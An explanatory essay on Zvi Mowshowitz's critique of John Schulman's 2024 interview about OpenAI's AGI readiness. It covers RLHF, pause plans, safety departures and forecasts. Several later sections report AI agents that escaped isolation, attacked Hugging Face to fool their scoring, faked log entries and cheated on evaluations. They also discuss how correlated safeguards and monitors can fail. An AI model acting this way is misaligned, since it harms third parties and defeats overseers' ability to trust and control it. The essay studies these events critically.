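# Zvi Mowshowitz on John Schulman's 2024 Dwarkesh Patel interview and OpenAI's readiness for AGI

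## Who are Schulman and Mowshowitz, and why did this interview matter?

On 15 May 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), a 95-minute interview with a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For about twelve minutes Patel pressed Schulman on what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived within a year or a few years. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Schulman said the company might slow down and would probably need to coordinate with its rivals, but admitted he had no good answer when asked what the companies would be waiting for during a joint pause. Within days he took over OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. On 21 May the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *On Dwarkesh's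 Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), which examined the interview for evidence of how Schulman would do the new job. Mowshowitz found no good plan for alignment in the interview but was "pleasantly surprised and impressed" by Schulman.

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience, then switched to robotics and machine learning. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that he did so partly because he wanted to work somewhere it was acceptable to talk about AGI. His specialty is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He helped develop PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a system in small steps to keep training stable. He led the creation of ChatGPT, and when Patel interviewed him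 he ran OpenAI's post-training team.

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He has never worked as an AI developer. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that has had him as a guest, lists his earlier careers as professional trader, game designer and competitor, and start-up founder. By 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week, enough that Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* called him the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. He reviews interviews by timestamp, noting what the speakers said and adding his own comments underneath.

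### Post-training and its limits

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of web text and code, until it can produce text resembling almost any of it. Schulman told Patel that this base model can take on all kinds of personas. It makes a poor assistant, though, because it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training narrows the model to one persona that answers questions and carries out tasks.

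Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and mark the better one. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant by trial and error until its outputs score well with the reward model. Schulman told Manke that the first OpenAI paper to resemble current practice, with Paul Christiano as first author, applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's safety team had taken up the idea because it wanted models to do what people ask. Work on summarizing text followed, and Schulman joined that work around the time GPT-3 finished training.

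The method greatly improved the models of 2024. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber when they could do neither. Schulman recalled that about 30 training examples fixed this, and that the correction carried over to abilities the examples didn't mention. Patel said GPT-4 had improved by about 100 Elo points since its release. Elo is a chess rating system, used here to rank chatbots by which answers people prefer, and a 100-point gap means the newer version wins about 64% of comparisons. Schulman credited most of that gain to post-training.

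RLHF rewards what a rater approves of, and approval is a good guide only as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. Schulman gave Patel a mild example of how approval may diverge from quality. Raters usually judge one message at a time, so a short reply or a clarifying question looks less complete than an answer that covers every possibility. This may be partly why chatbots have become long-winded. Wordiness is easy to notice, but a model could also write a huge program with a flaw that no rater can find. The rater would approve of code that looks right, and more training of the same kind would produce code that looks right more often, whether or not it works.

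OpenAI had acknowledged the problem in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. It wrote that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its existing techniques therefore "will not scale to superintelligence". It set up the Superalignment team to work on this, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then run it with vast amounts of computing power. Along the way, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected the misalignment.

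Leike's team had released InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model trained with RLHF. When he warned against expecting the techniques of the day to work on much more capable systems, he was describing the limits of something he had helped to build. Mowshowitz wrote in his review that he strongly agreed with this warning. But he had not expected the Superalignment team's approach to succeed either, and had hoped that its leaders would realize this and change course.

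Schulman started out less worried. He told Manke in 2023 that an AI takeover was "quite unlikely", and that some arguments for the danger were "a little far-fetched". He reasoned that models at the time learned to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of, and had no long-term goals that would give them a reason to change anything in the outside world. That reasoning applied to one way of training, which Schulman did not expect OpenAI to stay with. By the time he spoke to Patel, he expected models to carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, partly because they would be trained on longer tasks.

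People at OpenAI also used "AGI" for different things. The company's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Schulman gave Manke a more demanding definition, AI that can match or exceed human abilities "in basically every area", and added that the term had become a little vague. Patel based his questions on a more everyday idea, a model that one could hand work to and get it back done, as with a human colleague, which a company could build well before it met Schulman's definition.

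### The events of May 2024

The trouble at OpenAI began in November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He did not come back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024), but he formally remained at the company for another six months.

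On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Sutskever announced he was leaving. Leike immediately followed with a post that read only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Patel's interview appeared the next day. He and Schulman had recorded it earlier, since Schulman says in it that OpenAI is about to release the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities. Mowshowitz reprinted the whole statement in his 20 May post *OpenAI: Exodus*. In it, Leike says OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next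 generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment, and that he feared the company was not on course to get there. He wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The same day, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams "weeks ago". Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, including Sutskever and Leike. Another of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

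Leike's complaint about computing power followed a specific promise by OpenAI. When it announced the team, the company pledged that over four years it would put 20% of the computing power it had secured so far into the problem the team would work on. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. They said it got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had complained of the shortage under his own name, and a member of the team had separately told TechCrunch about refused requests.

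The pledge was also loosely worded. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year. On any reading, it was a fixed amount, a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Zack Stein-Perlman, in a comment Mowshowitz reprinted, pointed out that this amount might look quite small by 2027 because the company's use of computing power was growing exponentially. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while devoting a shrinking fraction of its resources to the problem.

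Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on 18 May. They wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releasing systems that act on users' behalf, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They added that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI". Mowshowitz complained that the reply contained nothing new, but it puts Schulman's answers to Patel in context. Three days after the interview appeared, Schulman's superiors were also describing an approach with no worked-out plan for AGI behind it.

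Schulman had taken over Leike's work, though reports described his role in slightly different words. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, drawing on Bloomberg, called him scientific lead for alignment, and Mowshowitz called him the new head of alignment. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that he had an expanded role as head of alignment science. OpenAI (2024) used that title on 28 May, when its board formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Schulman. Aleksander Madry, head of preparedness, and Lilian Weng, head of safety systems, led other safety work and also sat on the committee. Leike, meanwhile, had joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

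Schulman had therefore answered Patel as the head of post-training, before he had the alignment job. Mowshowitz saw this as an opportunity to learn how Schulman thought about AGI when he did not know he was about to become responsible for it. The timing also limits what anyone can infer about OpenAI. Schulman's job was to improve current models, and he was improvising about a scenario he considered unlikely in the coming year. His hesitations show what one senior, well-informed person was thinking, but they are weaker evidence of what Leike's or Madry's team had worked out on paper.

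### What OpenAI had in writing

Two of OpenAI's public documents were relevant to Patel's question. In the older one, the Charter, OpenAI said it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

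Companies rarely make such a promise, and OpenAI could easily avoid keeping it because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and had a better-than-even chance of success. The promise was still in force in May 2024, but OpenAI left it out of the principles it published in 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

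The second document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was newer and far more concrete. Released in a trial version in December 2023, it was a 27-page policy for testing the company's most advanced models for catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would run tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, after fine-tuning the model to bring out its dangerous abilities. The tests covered cybersecurity, persuasion, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's capacity to act autonomously. Each category received a score of low, medium, high or critical before and after safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported.

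The scores had consequences, which OpenAI spelled out as "safety baselines":

- With a score of low or medium after safeguards, OpenAI could release the model.
- With a score of high after safeguards, it could keep developing the model but not release it.
- With a score of critical after safeguards, it had to stop developing the model further.

OpenAI also undertook to match its security to any model that scored high or critical before safeguards, to keep the model from getting out.

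Mowshowitz had reviewed this policy in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* when it came out. He was very happy that it existed and thought it was better than he had expected. He also found it vague in several places, thought the critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it would work only if OpenAI honored its spirit and did not game the measurements.

The framework already covered part of what Patel asked about, since a dangerous enough score would stop a release or further development. These rules applied only to OpenAI. The Charter addressed other companies, but only if one trustworthy rival was close to reaching AGI first. Patel asked about a case where AGI turns out to be easier than anyone expected and several companies reach it at about the same time.

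## What did Schulman say OpenAI would do if AGI came early?

Patel put "plan for 2027 AGI" in the episode's title and headed the relevant chapter "Plan for AGI 2025", though Schulman had proposed neither date. The subject came up after Patel asked what would keep a model trained on long tasks from working like a human colleague. Schulman thought something probably would. He said models still struggled to think hard or pay attention to what people asked, and might lack an expert's taste or ease with ambiguity, but he admitted he couldn't say which weaknesses would matter most. Patel replied that in that case OpenAI should be planning for AGI "very soon". Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable, and Patel asked what the plan was if AGI came "in the next year or something".

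AGI next year was Patel's hypothesis. Schulman said he did not expect it, then added that it "could be two or three years instead", without saying how likely that was. He gave an estimate only at the end of the interview, when Patel asked for his median timeline for AI to replace Schulman's job and he said "Maybe five years." Since that was a median, two or three years was presumably the early end of what he considered plausible. He had made a similar forecast in 2022, when he told Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast *TalkRL*, that he expected AI to do better than people at most jobs in "five years or so", as part of a gradual process over 10 or 15 years. He also expected people to proclaim several models to be AGI and find out only later that each fell short.

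### Five questions about a pause

A plan for holding AI back has to specify what would trigger it, what would stop, who would have to follow it, how long it would last and what evidence would end it. Patel touched on all of these in his questions, and Schulman said much more about some than others.

Schulman said that if AGI came "way sooner than expected", OpenAI would want to be careful, because its understanding was "still rudimentary in a lot of ways". He later added that developers could slow down if things started to look "a little bit scary", and that they would want to run many tests during training for misbehavior and sudden jumps in ability. He gave no threshold for either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out thresholds, but he didn't mention them.

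Schulman said OpenAI could "maybe" hold off on training an even smarter model, train it in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from outside systems), or keep the model it already had from wide release. For a pause among several companies, he suggested halting further training, halting deployment or avoiding riskier kinds of training, but did not choose among them. If the companies kept training but released nothing, the gap between what they had built and what the world had adapted to would keep growing, and Patel was already worried about the "potential energy" that would one day come out. If they stopped training as well, the gap would grow more slowly, but they would not have more capable models to study.

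Patel then pointed out that other companies would have reached a similar level. Schulman called the game theory "a little tough to think through", but said that developers who are all trying to stay ahead may have to compromise on safety, so they would all need to agree on reasonable limits. He thought this was possible because training the largest models takes so much capital, and involves so many complex pieces, that only a few organizations can do it. He wasn't sure how they would keep the arrangement going for long, and he didn't say who would check that they complied or what would happen if one of them broke away.

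When Patel asked a third time what the companies would be waiting for, Schulman said "I don't have a good answer to that." At the start, he had spoken of slowing down until OpenAI was "pretty sure" it could deal with AGI safely. Shortly after the admission, he said the companies could deploy once they felt able to solve the technical problems of alignment "well enough". Both conditions describe a goal, but a company would still not know how sure it had to be, who would decide, or what research to do in the meantime. This gap is serious because a company with billions at stake would want to know what would end a pause before agreeing to one. Mowshowitz, who had never heard a good plan for this scenario either, did not hold the gap against Schulman.

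Patel also asked what proof of safety would look like. For a system that had suddenly jumped ahead, Schulman said he could give no "generic answer", and he didn't say what result would be good enough, but he did describe the evidence he would want. Developers could simulate a deployment and do red teaming, or deliberately try to make the system misbehave, under conditions much more likely to cause failure than the planned use. A system that holds up under harsh conditions has some margin for milder ones, provided it behaves the same way in a test as outside one. He also wanted defense in depth, so that no single safeguard had to work perfectly. The model should behave very well and strongly resist misuse, and developers should also monitor the deployed AIs for signs of trouble.

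### Small steps instead of a pause

Schulman hoped a lockdown would never be needed. He would rather see all developers continually release models that were each a little better than the last, while making sure that safety and alignment improved in line with capability at each step. Developers could then learn from one model's failures before the next could do more damage, and no large stock of unreleased capability would build up. If something looked scary, they could slow down.

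Schulman said he hoped for this outcome, but it suits a scenario in which progress is gradual. In Patel's scenario, a step that looked small could turn out to be very large. The approach also requires some way to tell whether safety has kept up. Schulman proposed tests for misbehavior and capability, but no way to compare progress on the two.

### RLHF, long tasks and the Flask app

Patel asked whether it made sense to train models on long tasks at all, given the risk of a sudden jump. Schulman replied that there was no need to be scared yet, since it was still hard to get models to do anything coherent. When they got better, he said, developers would have to make sure that nothing in the training gave a model a reason to turn against them, but this did not "seem like the hardest thing to do". RLHF felt "very safe" to him, even with very smart models, because a model trained that way is only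 trying to write a message people will approve of. He had given Manke the same reason in 2023.

In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. He had also told Chauhan that he was working on helping raters with hard tasks by having a second model criticize an answer before a person judges it. His confidence seems to have rested on how narrow the model's goal was. If the goal is only to write a pleasing message, a flawed reward produces a flawed message, and the model has no reason to do anything beyond that.

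A model that takes a long series of actions with tools has more room to go wrong. Schulman granted that it might do "a lot of wacky things" along the way, though he thought it would not necessarily have an incentive to do anything except produce a very good result. He then discussed instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference. He found it hard to imagine why a model would want to take over the world before coding a Flask app (a web application written in Python), but he said that telling it to "make money" might lead to "some nefarious behavior as an instrumental goal".

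An app is finished when it works, and extra power does little to improve it, but there is always more money to make, so more power always helps with that task. The argument is reassuring only if the goal a model learns in training is as limited as the request. Mowshowitz found this part of the interview worrisome.

Schulman had some doubts about long-task training himself. He listed avoiding "certain types of training that might be riskier" as one measure for a joint pause, and in a talk five months earlier he had named long-horizon reinforcement learning as a possibly dangerous type. Yet he also expected OpenAI to do more of it, and a pause that ruled it out would have deprived the company of one of the main sources of improvement he foresaw.

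### Keeping people in charge of AI-run firms

Later in the interview, Patel asked what would happen once AI can run entire companies. Schulman said society might not want to let it do so immediately, and that people could still oversee the important decisions even if models were good enough to run a successful business alone. He hoped people would remain "the drivers of what the AIs end up doing", since AI has no intrinsic desires unless developers put them there.

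Patel objected that any firm that did this would fall behind its competitors. He compared the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose human decisions take up a tenth of the time a project needs, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 19% as long, so the firm is about five times faster. Further improvements in AI could never make it more than ten times faster, but a rival with no people in the loop would not have this limit. The same would apply between countries.

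In that case, Schulman replied, "you would obviously need some kind of regulation" against running a whole company without people. Patel pointed out that regulators would have to define which processes were important, monitor every firm and win over every country, including China. Schulman said that either every country or all the providers of models and infrastructure would have to agree to require human involvement, and admitted that this was "definitely going to be non-trivial". Working through providers would involve fewer parties because few organizations can train the largest models, which is also why he thought a pause was possible. It also has the same weakness as a pause, because one provider that refuses can supply every firm that wants to drop its human managers.

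He also questioned whether firms run by AI would be better. They might do well most of the time but occasionally fail badly in unusual situations, which would give owners a practical reason to keep people involved. That reason is weaker if the failure comes years later or mostly hurts outsiders, because by then the firm may have driven its more careful competitors out of business. Schulman suggested that making people liable for the damage would change the incentives a bit. He thought it might be fine to let AIs run firms if alignment were completely solved and AIs were more accountable to people than people are. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* included a segment on how AI still struggled to run a business.

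In December 2023, Schulman (2023) had already warned in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that even well-aligned AI would create strong economic incentives to let it run companies, and perhaps militaries and governments. He mentioned proposals to pause development, called all the existing ideas flawed, and offered another that he considered "deeply flawed in its own ways". Under his proposal, developers would build AI systems that enforced a "leash" on themselves. Before any consequential action, such as a very large transaction or firing someone, the AI would have to get a human's approval. The person would have to understand the action's reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than just click "Okay", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them.

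He thought this was doable with the alignment methods of the time, and already useful. An assistant that asks before it spends money or hands over a password is harder to trick with phishing. But he expected "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" because it would slow things down, which is essentially the objection Patel later made. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. He gave the example of New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. When Patel pressed him on competition five months later, he suggested regulation as the remedy, without mentioning the leash or his earlier worry about regulators.

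### How his forecasts have fared

Schulman's most testable forecast was that models could carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, a period that ended in May 2026. He imagined a model that took high-level instructions, wrote the files, tested them, looked at the output and perhaps revised its work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Patel had guessed, using a looser measure, that the models of 2024 could work coherently for about five minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put OpenAI's o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes and GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The METR researcher who reported that figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities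 again* made forecasts for the year in mid-January and found them much too conservative a month later.

These figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. Even so, within Schulman's two years, models could often finish half a day's programming work. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had taken over most of the company's coding by the time OpenAI's chief scientist gave the interview summarized in *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*.

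METR then began to run out of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's later set took 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

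Schulman was also right about where models would still fall short. He had guessed that experts might still have better taste than models and handle ambiguity better, especially in research. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. It also chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

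In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They were weaker on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

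Those results are relevant to his forecasts about jobs. He told Chauhan that AI would beat people at most jobs in about five years, which would be 2027. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Schulman's five-year forecast for his own job runs to 2029. He has since moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, where he uses AI to search the literature and work through ideas, according to daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*. In September, METR (2026) thought that even Claude Mythos 5.2, which was substantially better than earlier models at tasks with checkable answers, probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated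 AI researcher by March 2028, about a year before Schulman's forecast ends.

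## What did Mowshowitz conclude, and do his criticisms hold?

Mowshowitz opened his review by concluding that Schulman lacked a good plan for alignment but was "far less confused about this fact than most others in similar positions". He didn't blame Schulman for having no plan for AGI arriving suddenly at several companies, since he had never heard a good one, and he thought Schulman's guesses were in roughly the right direction. Given everything else that had happened at OpenAI, he considered Schulman the best person the company could have put in the job. He reasoned that a co-founder with Schulman's record could fight for resources, and that people would listen if Schulman raised an alarm with the board or the public.

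Mowshowitz's praise of Schulman was relative to a limited group, because he doubted that anyone with a much better understanding of the dangers would have been willing to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. He had also said in advance what would satisfy him. In Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a podcast released two days before the review, the host, Nathan Labenz, warned Mowshowitz, who had not yet seen the interview, that it would give him "serious pause". Mowshowitz replied that the best plan is to work out what to do, and the "second best plan" is to admit that you don't know and start from scratch. He said he would be "perfectly happy" to hear that from someone so capable.

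Schulman met this standard only in part. Mowshowitz had in mind someone who would say that nobody knows how to align such a system, or what to do with it afterwards. Schulman admitted that he had no answer about what would end a joint pause, but he was much more confident about alignment, and said RLHF felt "very safe" to him. Mowshowitz's compliment about uncertainty therefore fits Schulman's comments on coordination better than those on alignment.

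### The harsher judgment of OpenAI

Mowshowitz judged the company much more severely, mostly on other evidence. He told Labenz that, unless OpenAI showed otherwise, people should assume it was an ordinary for-profit start-up with a culture hostile to safety work. He based this on Leike's warning, the computing power the Superalignment team never received, and the agreements OpenAI had departing employees sign.

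The journalist Kelsey Piper described those agreements on 17 May, in a post that Willison (2024) reproduced. They barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused and, according to Mowshowitz, gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

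Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause, was embarrassed by it and was already having the paperwork fixed. But as *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running account on the forum LessWrong, points out, a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. On 28 May, in *OpenAI: Fallout*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had for years explicitly threatened the equity of departing employees and given them little time to sign.

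The non-disparagement agreements made it harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI's alignment methods would work, though they had no direct bearing on the methods themselves. If former employees could lose a fortune by criticizing the company, their silence isn't reassuring. Outsiders therefore had to rely more on what current staff said in interviews like Schulman's.

### Slowing down "a little bit"

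Mowshowitz's bluntest criticism of Schulman himself was that his reactions involved "radically insufficient amounts of slowing down". Schulman's first answer about early AGI, for example, was that OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment "a little bit" until it was pretty sure it could deal with the system safely.

In Schulman's defense, he went on to suggest the much bigger steps of not training a smarter model at all and then having all the large developers pause. But his first answer was inconsistent. He also said that OpenAI's understanding was still rudimentary, and a company with a rudimentary understanding may have to wait a long time before it is "pretty sure" of anything. The criticism is fairer as a response to Schulman's first instinct than to his whole answer. Mowshowitz returned to the subject on Cognitive Revolution in August 2026, when he discussed OpenAI's failures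 in cybersecurity testing and why modest prudence may not be enough.

### AGI as a helpful colleague

Mowshowitz thought Schulman reacted so mildly partly because people at OpenAI used a very weak definition of AGI, and partly because Schulman didn't appreciate what it would mean for AI to do his own job. The first explanation is debatable, because Patel, not Schulman, described AGI as something like a human colleague, and Schulman had given Manke a much more demanding definition the year before.

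The second half is stronger. Near the end of the interview, Patel asked what would come after an assistant that can work with you on your screen. Schulman imagined something like Clippy, Microsoft's old animated paper clip, or a "helpful colleague in the cloud" that knows your whole project and suggests things to try. Patel then asked when AI would replace Schulman, who said maybe five years.

Schulman's job was to improve AI models. AI that could do that job could help build its own successors, in as many copies as OpenAI had chips to run, which would change far more than a better assistant would. Mowshowitz noticed that much of Schulman's thinking would suit a world where models become more useful without becoming much smarter, although Schulman said he did not expect progress to level off. Schulman seems to have been serious about his five-year estimate, even though he gave it in reply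 to the last question of a long interview, because he had told Chauhan much the same in 2022. But he doesn't seem to have thought through its consequences.

### Bounded tasks and the July 2026 break-in

Mowshowitz called Schulman's answer on instrumental convergence "worrisome". He thought Schulman was dismissing the danger that an AI with a limited task would act well outside that task. He credited Schulman with understanding the basic idea and admitting that an instruction such as "make money" could lead to trouble. Schulman's best defense is that he rejected only the extreme case, a takeover for the sake of a Flask app, and had acknowledged that long tasks with tools might produce "a lot of wacky things".

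A real case to test this against came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. The agents were told in their instructions that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

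OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the task, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

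This is strong evidence for Mowshowitz's general point. The task was narrow and its instructions were explicit, but the agents still sought information, access to other people's computers and control over the records of their own behavior, because these could help them pass. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

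Schulman's phrase "wacky things" describes the incident fairly well, but he was wrong to add that such a model wouldn't necessarily have an incentive to do anything except produce a very high-quality result. These agents were trying to get a passing score, and on an impossible task they couldn't get one honestly. Schulman had written about the gap between what developers reward and what they want, but he didn't apply that idea here.

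The incident is weaker evidence about the Flask app because a working app is possible, whereas many of these tasks were not, and the test was already about breaking into computers. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had not intended to release. METR put that model's share of the agents at about 95%, but the other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. METR also did not find agents seeking power for its own sake.

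METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions affect how far the case can be generalized. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also discussed what OpenAI had still not disclosed. But the incident was not a complete exception. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had counted 44 cases at the major developers in which agents faked results, escaped from test environments or went against what their users wanted.

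### Safeguards that fail together

Schulman wanted several layers of protection around a powerful model: good behavior, resistance to misuse, harsh testing, and monitoring. Mowshowitz predicted that such "messy solutions" would stop working once a model could outsmart the people using them. He thought Schulman had not considered what would happen if many of his assumptions failed at once.

The disagreement is about whether the layers of safeguards fail independently. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A model that can detect when it is being tested could cause such shared misses, because it could behave well in the test, appear trustworthy to its developers and predict what the monitor checks for.

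The events of July 2026 partly bear this out. The same effort to beat the scoring led agents to get around their isolation and look for ways to falsify the records a monitor would read. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but all of them were small tests, and it saw no agent succeed in erasing its past actions. At least one layer held up well, because the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, and METR could read in it what they were trying to do.

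METR's method had a similar weakness. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Schulman was less complacent about his methods than the criticism suggests. Later in the interview, he told Patel that for higher-stakes uses OpenAI would have to think about RLHF "in a much different way", and that current methods might not be enough. Mowshowitz had no better method to offer. He told Labenz that he had once tried to persuade Leike that the Superalignment team's ideas would fail, and that Leike was reasonable not to believe him, because Mowshowitz hadn't backed up his bold claims well enough. Mowshowitz is right that safeguards can fail together, but that is a reason to test whether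 they do, not evidence that using several is a mistake.

### Gradual progress and regulation

Mowshowitz also objected that Schulman, like the rest of OpenAI, assumed that progress would be gradual and that methods that had worked before would keep working. Schulman had considered a jump, though. He told Patel there might be "phase transitions", where a model that reaches a certain level can suddenly handle much longer tasks. He reasoned that people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for next month as for the next century, so a model that learned to plan at all might do so at many timescales. Yet he hoped for frequent small releases, a plan that depends on this not happening too abruptly.

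By METR's measures, the length of tasks that models can complete has grown very fast since then, but over a series of models and not in one leap. That is closer to the world Schulman hoped for, but it did not guarantee that developers would learn from small failures before large ones came. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the break-in, but these warning signs did not prevent it. METR wasn't asked to examine those earlier incidents, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

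Mowshowitz was gentler on regulation. He thought Schulman had some common confusions about the available options and about where governments or companies could usefully intervene, but added that this had not been Schulman's department. The exchange about AI-run firms supports this criticism. Schulman first suggested a rule for the firms themselves. He turned to the few model providers, a more practical place to intervene, only after Patel asked whether it would be better to solve the problem before deployment.

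### How other people reacted

One reader who replied to the review thought Mowshowitz had been far too generous. The reader pointed to the repeated "maybe" in Schulman's answer about being careful, where he suggested maybe not training the smarter version and maybe not deploying it at scale. The reader considered these precautions the bare minimum and thought Schulman sounded as if he were guessing from experience instead of describing a plan. Mowshowitz had taken the same hesitation as honesty. Both may be right, since Schulman could have been honestly admitting that he had no plan.

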